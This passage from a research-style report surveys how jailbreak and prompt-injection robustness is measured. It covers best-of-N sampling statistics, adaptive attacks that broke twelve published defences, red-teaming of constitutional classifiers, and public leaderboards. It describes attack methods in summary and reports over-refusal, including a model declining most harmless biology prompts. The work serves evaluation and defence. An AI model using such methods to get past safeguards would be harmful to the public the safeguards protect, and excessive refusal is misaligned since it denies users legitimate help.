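| 1,000 | 99.996% | 1% | 66% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 1% | 83% |

A model that wrongly answers 1% of harmful requests may fail in two ways. If each request has a 1% chance of succeeding on every attempt, an attacker can get almost anything by trying often enough, and limiting the number of attempts would help. If the same 1% of requests always succeed, repetition is useless, but anyone who wants one of those requests answered gets it immediately, so the specific gaps in the model's refusals need to be repaired.

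### Where the power law comes from

The last column of the table shows a case between the two extremes, where each request's chance of breaking follows a beta distribution, a family of curves for probabilities, with parameters 0.3 and 29.7. A few requests break easily, while 38% of all requests break less than once in 1,000 attempts on average.

After k attempts, most requests with p well above 1/k have broken, and most with p well below 1/k have not. The share still unbroken is therefore roughly the share of requests with p below 1/k. Suppose that the share of requests with p below a small number x is proportional to x^b. Then

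Share of requests unbroken after k attempts ≈ c × k^(−b)

where c is a constant. This is a power law. In the example b is 0.3, so each tenfold increase in attempts halves the unbroken share, from 64% to 34% to 17%. The chance that any single request survives falls exponentially, which is much faster. The average falls slowly because harder and harder requests make up what is left.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved that this kind of spread near zero is sufficient and, under mild conditions, necessary for a power law. They were explaining a pattern from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, in which Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) attacked eight systems with random variations of 159 harmful requests, using only the finished text of the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful help on 0.6% of the requests when asked once without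 variation. With variations, the rate was 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000. GPT-4o reached 50% after 100 attempts per request, at a total cost of $9, and 89% after 10,000. The researchers checked the apparent successes by hand.

They fitted the curve

−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b)

where N is the number of attempts. When the success rate is high, the left side is close to the unbroken share, so this is nearly the same law. From the first 1,000 attempts on text, they predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for the models that turned out to be easiest to break. Llama 3 8B also broke faster than a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found that every request to it broke within the allowed attempts, so it had no group of very hard requests to slow the curve.

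### Later measurements

Later studies support the rapid growth but cast doubt on the exact law. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fitted a beta distribution to the results of 100 attempts per request and used it to predict the success rate after 1,000. Across three attacks, two models and two judges, the average error was 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method treats each request's observed success rate as its true p, so it counts any request that had no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable. Its predictions were off by 12.0 points.

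Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can reverse with more attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a specially trained attack model did better than random variations on the first attempt. By the fifteenth, random variations were ahead, and after 1,000 attempts they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the attack model. An evaluator who allowed only one attempt per request would have wrongly concluded that the attack model was more dangerous.

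Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the power-law exponent b is constant. In tests of two small Qwen2.5 models with up to 10,000 attempts on each of 400 requests, b rose from about 0.1 after two attempts to above 2 after several hundred. A model in which b drifts upwards predicted the share of requests still unbroken to within a typical factor of 1.2, while the beta distribution was off by a factor of 1.7 to 2. A power law with a fixed b would therefore overstate how many requests survive a very long attack.

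Other researchers had reported that success eventually speeds up to an exponential rate. Biroli attributes this to the test's limited size. Once only the hardest request in the set remains, the average follows that one request, whose chance of withstanding every attempt falls exponentially. A larger set would contain harder requests and follow the slower curve for longer. These experiments used small open models, mostly with random changes to the model's internal representation of the text, so the value of b for frontier models may be quite different.

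More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, a model that never gives harmful help will appear to fail on 63% of requests after 1,000 attempts at each. Real judges can be much worse. In Biroli's tests, one judge flagged 4.4% of answers and another flagged 0.3% of the same set. When people checked samples of the flagged answers, they agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) repeated requests without changing them and measured a success rate of 100% with a check for refusal phrases, but 50% with a language model as judge. An informal manual review gave 42%, so repetition produced real failures, but far fewer than the refusal-phrase check suggested.

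### What a test should report

A success rate at one number of attempts cannot distinguish the imaginary models in the table above. A test should therefore report rates at several numbers of attempts, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. This need not take a separate experiment for each. If a tester makes M attempts at a request and s of them succeed, the chance that a random selection of k attempts contains a success is

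1 − C(M − s, k) / C(M, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one success in 100 attempts, for instance, the rate for 10 attempts is 10%. Averaging over requests gives the whole curve up to M attempts.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) warns that this predicts an attacker's success only if the attempts differ. If the attack always sends the same text and the model always gives the same answer, 1,000 attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. Hughes and colleagues saw almost exactly this when they repeated unchanged requests with the randomness in the model's answers turned off. Testers therefore need to state what varied between attempts, as well as the thinking setting, the attacking model and the judge's error rate. They should also report the computing or money spent along with the number of attempts, because Ehghaghi and colleagues showed that some attempts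 use more than others.

The other essential result is the spread across requests, meaning how many never broke, how many broke occasionally and how many broke nearly every time. Biroli found that, for a given typical difficulty, a wider spread makes a model easier to break with few attempts but harder to break completely with many. Whether a wider or narrower spread is safer depends on how many attempts an attacker can make and which requests they care about. If the few requests that always break are the most dangerous ones, a low average success rate doesn't show that the model is safe. Testers should therefore publish the number of successes for each request, or at least for each type of harm.

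## Defences re-tested by attackers who adapt to them

Most of the attacks described so far were general methods, not tailored to a particular defence. A defence can look almost perfect against such attacks and still fail against an attacker who knows its design.

### Why fixed tests mislead

Let R(d, a) be the success rate of an attack a against a defence d. A fixed test measures R(d, a₀), where a₀ is a set of attacks that existed before the defence did. An adaptive attacker studies d first, then looks for the best attack the budget allows:

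Adaptive success rate = max R(d, a), over every attack a within the budget

This is never lower than R(d, a₀), provided the old attacks are also within the budget. It can be much higher, because developers often train on attacks like a₀ and choose d partly for its results against them. The hardened Go programs, for example, almost always beat older adversaries but often lost to new ones.

Researchers learned this earlier with image classifiers. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven seemed robust because they obscured the slope of the loss. The classifiers' errors remained, and the researchers broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly by approximating the missing slope. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences, although the developers had tried to test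 them with adaptive attacks. Adversarial training was an exception. Nasr and colleagues note that it gave image classifiers real robustness when developers searched for new attacks throughout training, but only against the kind of attack they had searched for.

Nasr and colleagues argue that tests of language-model defences are now worse than tests of image defences were a decade ago. Developers often reuse published jailbreaks, or run a general attack with little computing power and without adapting it to the defence.

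### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

To show how much this matters, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers. The defences fall into four groups:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the prompt. They mark the text the model should trust, repeat the user's request after the untrusted text, or add a safety instruction optimised against known attacks.
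- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate filters that look for attacks.
- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. MELON, for example, runs the model again without the user's request and raises an alarm if it takes the same actions, since these must come from the untrusted text.

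For each defence, the researchers chose the most promising of four kinds of attack. The first used the model's internals to follow the gradient of the loss. The second trained a language model to write attacks, rewarding it for progress. The third used a language model to revise the best attacks found so far, with up to 800 queries per case. The fourth was a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

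The automated attacks succeeded at least about 90% of the time against ten of the twelve defences. Against MetaSecAlign, for instance, the success rate was 2% on a fixed test and 96% with an adaptive attack. Data Sentinel failed in every case, though the researchers measured this differently, by how accurately the model did the attacker's task. PIGuard did best, but attacks still succeeded 71% of the time.

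These figures depend on the model behind the defence. The next table compares two models on AgentDojo, a test in which an AI agent does office and travel tasks while reading text that may contain injected instructions. "Useful tasks" is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed, and the other columns show attack success rates.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: useful tasks | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini: useful tasks | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
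|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 72% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 76% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 75% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 42% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 54% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 77% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 61% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 66% | 0% | 71% |

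GPT-5 Mini resisted every fixed attack even with no defence, so that test could not measure whether any defence helped. The adaptive attack succeeded 47% to 81% of the time. Without defences, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about equally useful, but GPT-5 Mini resisted a quarter of the adaptive attacks and Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted none. Average performance on these tasks was therefore a poor guide to robustness. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger attack budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well.

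Some defences reduced the attacker's success, but models using them often completed far fewer useful tasks. PIGuard nearly halved the number that Gemini completed. A filter tuned to raise fewer false alarms would probably also miss more attacks.

The automated search succeeded against MELON more often when it had a full description of the defence, which an attacker could get by reading the paper. On Llama 3.3 70B, its success rate was 76% without the description and 95% with it.

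People were the most effective attackers. At least one contestant succeeded on each of 29 combinations of task, model and defence, while the automated search succeeded on 69% of them. This comparison favours the contestants, because hundreds of people took part and the search had a single run. Three contestants tried all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two had lower success rates than the search.

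The contest also shows how a defence can reduce the success rate per attempt without stopping attackers. On one task, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking turned on, but only 0.4% did after the organisers added MELON. At that rate, 500 independent attempts would still have an 87% chance of at least one success. With GPT-5 at low thinking effort, MELON did not lower the rate, which went from 1.9% to 2.4%.

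Nasr and colleagues left out one promising group of defences, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Injected text cannot change a plan that already exists, so this design would have blocked the attacks in most of the chosen cases. But such an agent cannot do tasks in which the next step depends on what it reads.

### Re-tests from 2026

Later re-tests found the same pattern, though the size of the gap varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack on each of several defences with the most successful adaptive one. The average success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive attacks on a small Qwen3 model, and by 11.5 percentage points on a small Llama model. These increases are much smaller than those Nasr and colleagues found, perhaps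 because the attackers were weaker.

A developer's own adaptive test can also be too weak. The developers of JBShield, a detector that reads a model's internal activity, reported that adaptive attacks never succeeded against it. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) notes that they gave few details of those attacks and released no code for them. In the paper's own tests, a standard attack also failed, but an attack aimed directly at the detector's two warning scores evaded it.

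One kind of defence held in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), which used an AI attacker that learned over hundreds of rounds how to extract secrets from a model's prompt. The attacker made more than 20,000 attempts on nine configurations, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself failed. The defence that held used ordinary program code to check each answer before it reached the user, and it let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. This is encouraging, but such a check is better suited to protecting a known secret than to blocking harmful advice, which has no fixed wording for a program to look for.

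### Constitutional classifiers

The best evidence that dedicated work can protect against harmful advice comes from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) added two filters to a Claude model to stop it from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both filters are language models. One checks the user's input, and the other scores the answer as Claude writes it and can stop it partway through. To train the filters, the researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of rules about what to allow and what to block, and used a language model to generate examples from it. To add variety, they translated and reworded the examples and put some in the style of known jailbreaks.

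The researchers then paid outsiders to try to break a prototype (red-teaming). They told the participants how the system was designed, gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). No jailbreak in their 113 reports got the prototype to answer all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

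The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a usable product. Compared with the unprotected model, a later version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computing by 23.7%, and it cut the success rate of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. But the red-teamers had not attacked this version, so the human testing and the low figures for refusals and computing apply to different systems.

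Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public test in February 2025 in which participants tried to get a model protected by filters to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. Participants had an automatic grader to check whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker would lack. Anthropic did not update the filters during the test.

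In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to fix weaknesses that further testing had revealed. The first system checked inputs and outputs separately, and some attacks looked harmless in each. Its replacement, an exchange classifier, checks the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This took 50% more computing, so the researchers added a first stage that uses little computing and sends only suspicious conversations to a stronger filter. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity.

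Paid red-teamers attacked all four designs. In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives, and universal if it gets the model to answer all eight.

| System | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Of these, universal | Computing for filters (first system = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
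| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final version adds only about 1% to the computing needed to run a model. It also reports a refusal rate 87% lower than the original 0.38%, but the drop is about a third when compared with the first-generation system in the table.

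The evidence of greater robustness is weaker because so few attempts succeeded. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average. If attempts were independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding no more than one. At the two-stage system's rate, that chance would be 48%, so the results do not show that the final version is more robust than the two-stage one. The researchers also changed the rewards and half the questions between campaigns, and the filters guarded different Claude models.

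The 1,736 hours of red-teaming on the final version still show that a universal jailbreak was not easy to find, but they do not show that none exists. The paid programme for the two-stage system also found no universal jailbreak, yet Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

These filters also show one way capability can help. Sharma and colleagues trained filters from five sizes of Claude model on the same amount of data, and the larger ones caught more jailbreaks, including kinds they had not been trained on. But the developers had to build and train the filters for this purpose. When the researchers replayed a sample of the red-teamers' prompts, Claude's ordinary safety training reduced the success rate only from about 16% to 14%, while adding both filters reduced it to 0.5%. Both results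 come from fixed sets of attacks.

### Comparing broken and unbroken defences

Nasr and colleagues counted each goal separately, whereas Anthropic looked mainly for one method that worked on every question. The two measures can give opposite results. In Anthropic's first red-teaming programme, even the hardest of the ten questions was answered in four reports with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and the easiest in more than 30. The attack success rate counted by question was therefore 100%, although no one found a universal jailbreak.

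Sharma and colleagues think the first figure overstates the danger, because many of the successful answers were long, vague and scored well by exploiting the grader. No participant got more than six answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, even when the researchers combined all their reports. They also argue that a universal jailbreak matters most because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice would need reliable help with nearly all of them. If an attacker needs detailed answers for ten steps and has a 60% chance of getting each one, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

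The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed by this goal, since a jailbreak that worked on only some questions would also reveal a worrying gap. His objection is a good one, because the calculation assumes that steps are independent and equally hard, but an attacker can retry, combine several jailbreaks or find the missing steps elsewhere. Someone who already has most of the knowledge might need only one answer. The universal-jailbreak standard suits a novice who needs help throughout, so a developer worried about experts needs results for each question.

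The twelve broken defences do not show that a company's full set of safeguards would fail. Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each defence alone, against an attacker whom nobody could ban. Three of the four filters used small language models, and most of the attacks were prompt injections, which are hard to filter because the injected instruction may be an ordinary one, such as to delete a file. Detailed weapons instructions are easier to recognise. However, the fourth filter, Model Armor, is a commercial product, and Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks also worked when they combined several filters.

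Success in one subject is also weak evidence of success in others. Anthropic's red-teaming covered weapons of mass destruction. In July 2026, *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that a Russian-speaking hacker had built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. This shows that "no universal jailbreak" applied only to the subject tested, but it is not evidence against the weapons filters.

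### What a sound re-test needs

Attackers in a test should know how the defence works. Security engineers have assumed since the nineteenth century that an enemy will learn a system's design, and the MELON results show how much that knowledge can matter. By this standard, the human contest run by Nasr and colleagues was too easy on the defences, because the organisers did not tell participants which defences they might face. Sharma and colleagues did describe their system to red-teamers. Attackers also need to see how their attempts fail and have the chance to try again. In the 21 scenarios in Jain, Hartmann and Li's *Adaptive Adversaries*, attackers succeeded at most 1% of the time on their first turn, so a test that stopped there would reveal very little about what a persistent attacker could do.

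A test should also state the attacker's budget, including expert hours, but researchers disagree about how large it should be. Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed a lot of computing, and argue that a defence is not secure if a day of computing on a cluster of processors can break it. Ehghaghi and colleagues reply that real attackers weigh costs against rewards, so a defence can succeed by making attacks too expensive. Each view is reasonable for some threats. High costs may deter a spammer, but a state that wants a weapon could easily pay for a day of computing.

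Defences should be tested by both human and automated attackers, since each finds attacks that the other misses. Experts with automated tools broke a system that had survived a large paid programme. Human attackers also need a reason to keep going. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their red-teamers were paid once an answer was half as detailed as an unguarded model's, so the red-teamers had little incentive to look for anything stronger.

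Testers must also check that harmless requests still get answers, and testing on ordinary traffic isn't enough. Sharma and colleagues found that their usable version refused chemistry questions more often, and these are a small part of all traffic but matter a great deal to chemists. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) found that existing detectors wrongly flagged many harmless prompts that look malicious and missed almost all adaptive attacks. For AI agents, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) also proposes measuring how often a defence asks the user for approval, since people who get too many requests may stop reading them.

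Finally, the test should cover the whole system as users will meet it, with a precise definition of success. In the first red-teaming programme, one apparent universal jailbreak was caused by a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter had flagged an answer. The filter had worked, but an attacker would still have received the text. For agents, the definition of success should also account for timing. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the harmful action happens before the first alarm. People should then check a sample of the results, because automated attackers learn to exploit the scoring. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, one attacker got high scores against StruQ by repeating the target phrase many times, which revealed nothing about the defence.

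## Public tests and contests on deployed models

The re-tests above mostly tested one defence at a time, but someone who misuses a chatbot faces all of a company's safeguards at once. Several organisations now attack these chatbots and publish a score for each model, so readers can check whether the more capable models are harder to break.

### What a universal jailbreak costs

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, tested the flagship models of four companies in the summer of 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find one universal jailbreak for each model. Adam Gleave and Kellin Pelrine, who worked on the Go attacks, are co-authors. The testers had the same access as any paying customer, so they could send requests and read the finished answers.

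They gathered 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which an attacker can combine in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. They tried each combination on harmful requests in five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To count as a universal jailbreak for a subject, a combination had to work on at least half of 8 requests, then on at least half of 24 others, and finally on at least 75% of the full set of 72.

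| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | none found |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | none found |

About 6% of the random combinations were universal against Grok in at least one subject, compared with 77% of the expert's combinations.

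The costs in the table are simple averages, the money spent on a model divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also calculated a stricter figure for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak, wants to be sure it is reliable, and gains nothing from near-copies of it. By this measure, Grok costs between $102 and $206 to break, depending on the domain, and Gemini between $307 and $581. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists only $24 for Grok in the cyber domain. That seems to be a simple average, because the stricter figure for the same domain is $206, the highest of Grok's four. The dollar amounts depend heavily on the definition, but the ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried.

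For GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak would cost more than $14,200, if one exists. This figure is a statistical bound. If none of 1,000 sampled combinations works, the true share that work could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, and the bound is roughly the cost of a search at that rate. The same figure appears for every model and subject where no universal jailbreak was found, including Grok in biology, so it doesn't show which of them is the most robust.

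The bound also applies only to this kind of search, which left out attacks that adjust to the target's answers. The researchers say such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The results are therefore firm evidence of weakness in Grok and Gemini, but they show only that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed a demanding fixed test.

The automated judge may also have missed some jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels on 600 answers and found that it missed 23.6% of real successes and counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If the misses fall at random, a jailbreak that really works on 95% of requests would score about 73%, below the 75% threshold. In biology, the judge missed a third of real successes, so even a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67%. This may partly explain why none of the four models had a universal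 jailbreak in biology, but it can't be the whole reason, because ten of the expert's combinations counted as universal in biology against an earlier model, Grok 4.3.

Before using any jailbreak, the researchers sent each of the 360 harmful requests ten times in plain form. Claude Fable 5 never gave harmful help, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each did so on one request, and Grok 4.5 did on 15. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore have looked equally safe in a test that used only plain requests, but 231 of the expert's 500 combinations were universal against Gemini and none were against GPT-5.6 Sol.

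### The same model in different subjects

Companies differ in both the capability of their models and the effort they put into safeguards, so comparing companies cannot separate the effects of the two. Comparing subjects within one model comes closer to separating them, because the model's general capability is the same for every subject. In the table, the percentage is the share of plain harmful requests that the company's servers rejected before the model wrote anything, averaged over the two halves of the test set. The dollar figure is the stricter estimate of the cost of a universal jailbreak.

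| Subject | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39%; $102 | 1%; $307 | 1%; none found | 100%; none found |
| Biological | 82%; none found | 99%; none found | 90%; none found | 100%; none found |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6%; $136 | 0%; $393 | 11%; none found | 100%; none found |
| Explosives | 0%; $164 | 0%; $316 | 8%; none found | 100%; none found |
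| Cyber | 0%; $206 | 0%; $581 | 88%; none found | 100%; none found |

Grok and Gemini withstood the attacks only in biology, the one subject where an outer filter rejected most plain requests. In other subjects, the filter did little and the attacks succeeded easily. This is the pattern we would expect if the developers had concentrated on preventing misuse for biological weapons, rather than if greater capability had made the models more robust in general.

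The filter isn't the only thing that matters, though. Grok's servers rejected 39% of plain chemical requests, yet chemistry was its cheapest subject to break. GPT-5.6 Sol had almost no such filtering for chemical requests and still had no universal jailbreak. Its protection must come from something else, such as refusal training, checks on its answers, or filters that react to the jailbreak rather than the plain request.

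Successive versions from one developer show the same unevenness. Grok 4.5 had none of the biological jailbreaks that the expert had found in Grok 4.3, but it had as many jailbreaks or more in each of the other four subjects. Neither Claude Fable 5 nor Anthropic's previous flagship, Claude Opus 4.8, had any universal jailbreaks. But according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*, Fable 5 completed 16.1% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real remote work, which was about double the result for Opus 4.8. Because both models had zero universal jailbreaks, the jailbreak test cannot show whether this gain in capability also improved robustness.

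Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards. Anthropic introduced its constitutional classifiers in a product in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced several layers of protection in July 2025. An explanation based on safeguards fits the differences between subjects better than one based on capability, although the study did not measure what any company spent.

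### Break rates and expert time

Gray Swan, a company that tests models for AI developers, publishes results for newer models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt at a jailbreak succeeds. The test includes both single messages and longer conversations, and Gray Swan keeps the requests private so that developers cannot train on them. The tracker covers 54 models in chemistry and biology, including three released in November 2026:

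| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Over 50 independent attempts, a success rate of 1.4% per attempt would give about a 51% chance of at least one success, and a rate of 5.7% would give about a 95% chance.

These rates do not contradict FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's earlier model, because Gray Swan counts a break on a single request, while FAR.AI required one method to work on three-quarters of a subject.

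GPT-6.2 Astra is more capable than Gemini 4 Neon on general tests and also harder to break, but the two come from different developers, so something other than capability may explain the difference in robustness. GPT-6.2 Sol is a better comparison because OpenAI released both models at the same time, with Astra as the flagship. Astra's attack success rates are lower than Sol's by 0.9 and 0.4 percentage points. Capability may explain that gap, but so may small differences in safeguards or chance.

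Gray Swan also runs public contests. In one held from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to AI models and achieved 157,308 breaks, a rate of 2.8%. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. GPT-6.1 Terra may not have been a flagship, since OpenAI had used the name Terra in its GPT-5.6 series for a model below the top one.

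The average success rate over all messages is a poor measure of what a skilled attacker can do. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke any model, and they averaged 133 breaks each. Gray Swan counts every user message as an attempt, so someone who succeeds in every conversation but needs ten messages each time has a success rate of 10%.

Progress is also hard to measure from one contest to the next. Gray Swan (2025) reported 62,000 breaks in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in a contest it ran that year with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. That rate of 3.4% is slightly above the 2.8% of November 2026, but the participants, models and tasks all changed, and the 2025 contest concerned harmful actions by AI agents.

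Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, described the longer trend in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). In the first contest, in September 2024, participants broke some Chinese open models within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, though skilled participants could usually break them within about a day. Fredrikson said developers have since made their models substantially more robust. However, attacks on AI agents now require more technical skill, so fewer people are able and willing to carry them out. A falling break rate could therefore reflect weaker attackers as well as better safeguards. Gray Swan also has a commercial interest in these results, because it works for several of the companies whose models it tests, and some of them sponsor its prizes.

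Measuring expert time avoids some of the problems with counting messages. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed by a factor of 40 for certain harmful requests, from ten minutes to almost seven hours. The result shows that safeguards can improve quickly, but a comparison of two models cannot show how much of the change came from capability. The time also depends on which experts do the work and what tools they have. Despite the added delay, AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

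The form of the attack can also change a model's ranking. Cisco's *proprietary problems* (2026) compared single-message attacks with attacks spread over a conversation. The difference in success rate ranged from −35 percentage points for Amazon's Nova Lite to +55 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In July 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cisco researchers had got past the safeguards of major chatbots within five turns, with success rates of up to 88%. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in biology that same month, but its attackers used fixed messages and needed a method that worked across most of the subject.

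### Whole products and bare models

A test of a company's product measures all its safeguards, including filters that a test of the model alone leaves out, so the two can give opposite results. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, which studies biological risks, describes testing the same underlying model with different safeguards. The test requests were for help evading screening, a check meant to stop dangerous orders. With OpenAI's full safeguards, the model refused every request. With the outer biological filters turned off, an early variant rarely refused, although its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had refused in an earlier test of this kind.

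A newer OpenAI model had become worse at refusing requests without the help of outer filters. SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October 2026 and received updated versions on 6 November. The new variant refused every request even without the outer filters. Testing only the finished product would have missed the problem, because the filters hid it. This is better evidence than most comparisons between companies, because SecureBio tested one model before and after a change in its safeguards. However, the requests were fixed, so the result is weaker evidence of resistance to an attacker who adapts.

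Whether to test a model with or without its filters depends on the attacker. Someone who uses a company's website has to get past every layer of protection, but anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run the model without filters. Testing a closed model without its filters is still useful because it shows what protection would remain if an attacker got past them.

Open models can respond differently to the same dangerous request from one run to the next. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports on a test of 15 open-weight models by Arena, the company that grew out of Chatbot Arena. Arena selected 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave each request to each model five times. The models worked as agents in a sandbox with no internet access. On average, they complied in about 15% of runs, but they complied at least once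 in five runs on 28.8% of requests.

MiniMax's M3.1 Flash did worst, complying in 44.2% of runs and at least once on 68.3% of requests. If it had been equally likely to comply with every request in every run, the second figure would be about 95%. The model must therefore have complied almost every time with some requests and almost never with others.

The most capable model was not the safest here either. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small complied with dangerous requests in 3.6% of runs, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model at the time, complied in 8.4%. Nobody tried to persuade the models or disguise the requests, so these are average-case results. They suggest that an agent's first step matters. Models that immediately used a tool went on to comply 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that first replied in text. In 29.5% of cases, a model refused only after it had taken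 some action, and a score based on its final answer would not reflect this.

Even a test of the right product can go out of date. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests with 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. Most models' results stayed about the same between 6 October and 5 November 2026, but in early November the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. A company can change its filters without releasing a new model, so a robustness score should include the test date as well as the model name.

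That 37% also shows that strict safeguards can block legitimate use, since the model refused most of the harmless biology prompts. The FAR.AI test did not measure such false refusals. Claude Fable 5's servers rejected all 360 plain harmful requests, but this result alone does not show how well they distinguish dangerous questions from legitimate ones.

### Do safety scores just measure capability?

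Richard Ren and colleagues argued in *Safetywashing* (2024) that many tests sold as measures of safety mostly measure capability. They collected results from dozens of models on standard capability benchmarks and combined them into one score:

Capability of a model = w1·z1 + w2·z2 + … + wn·zn

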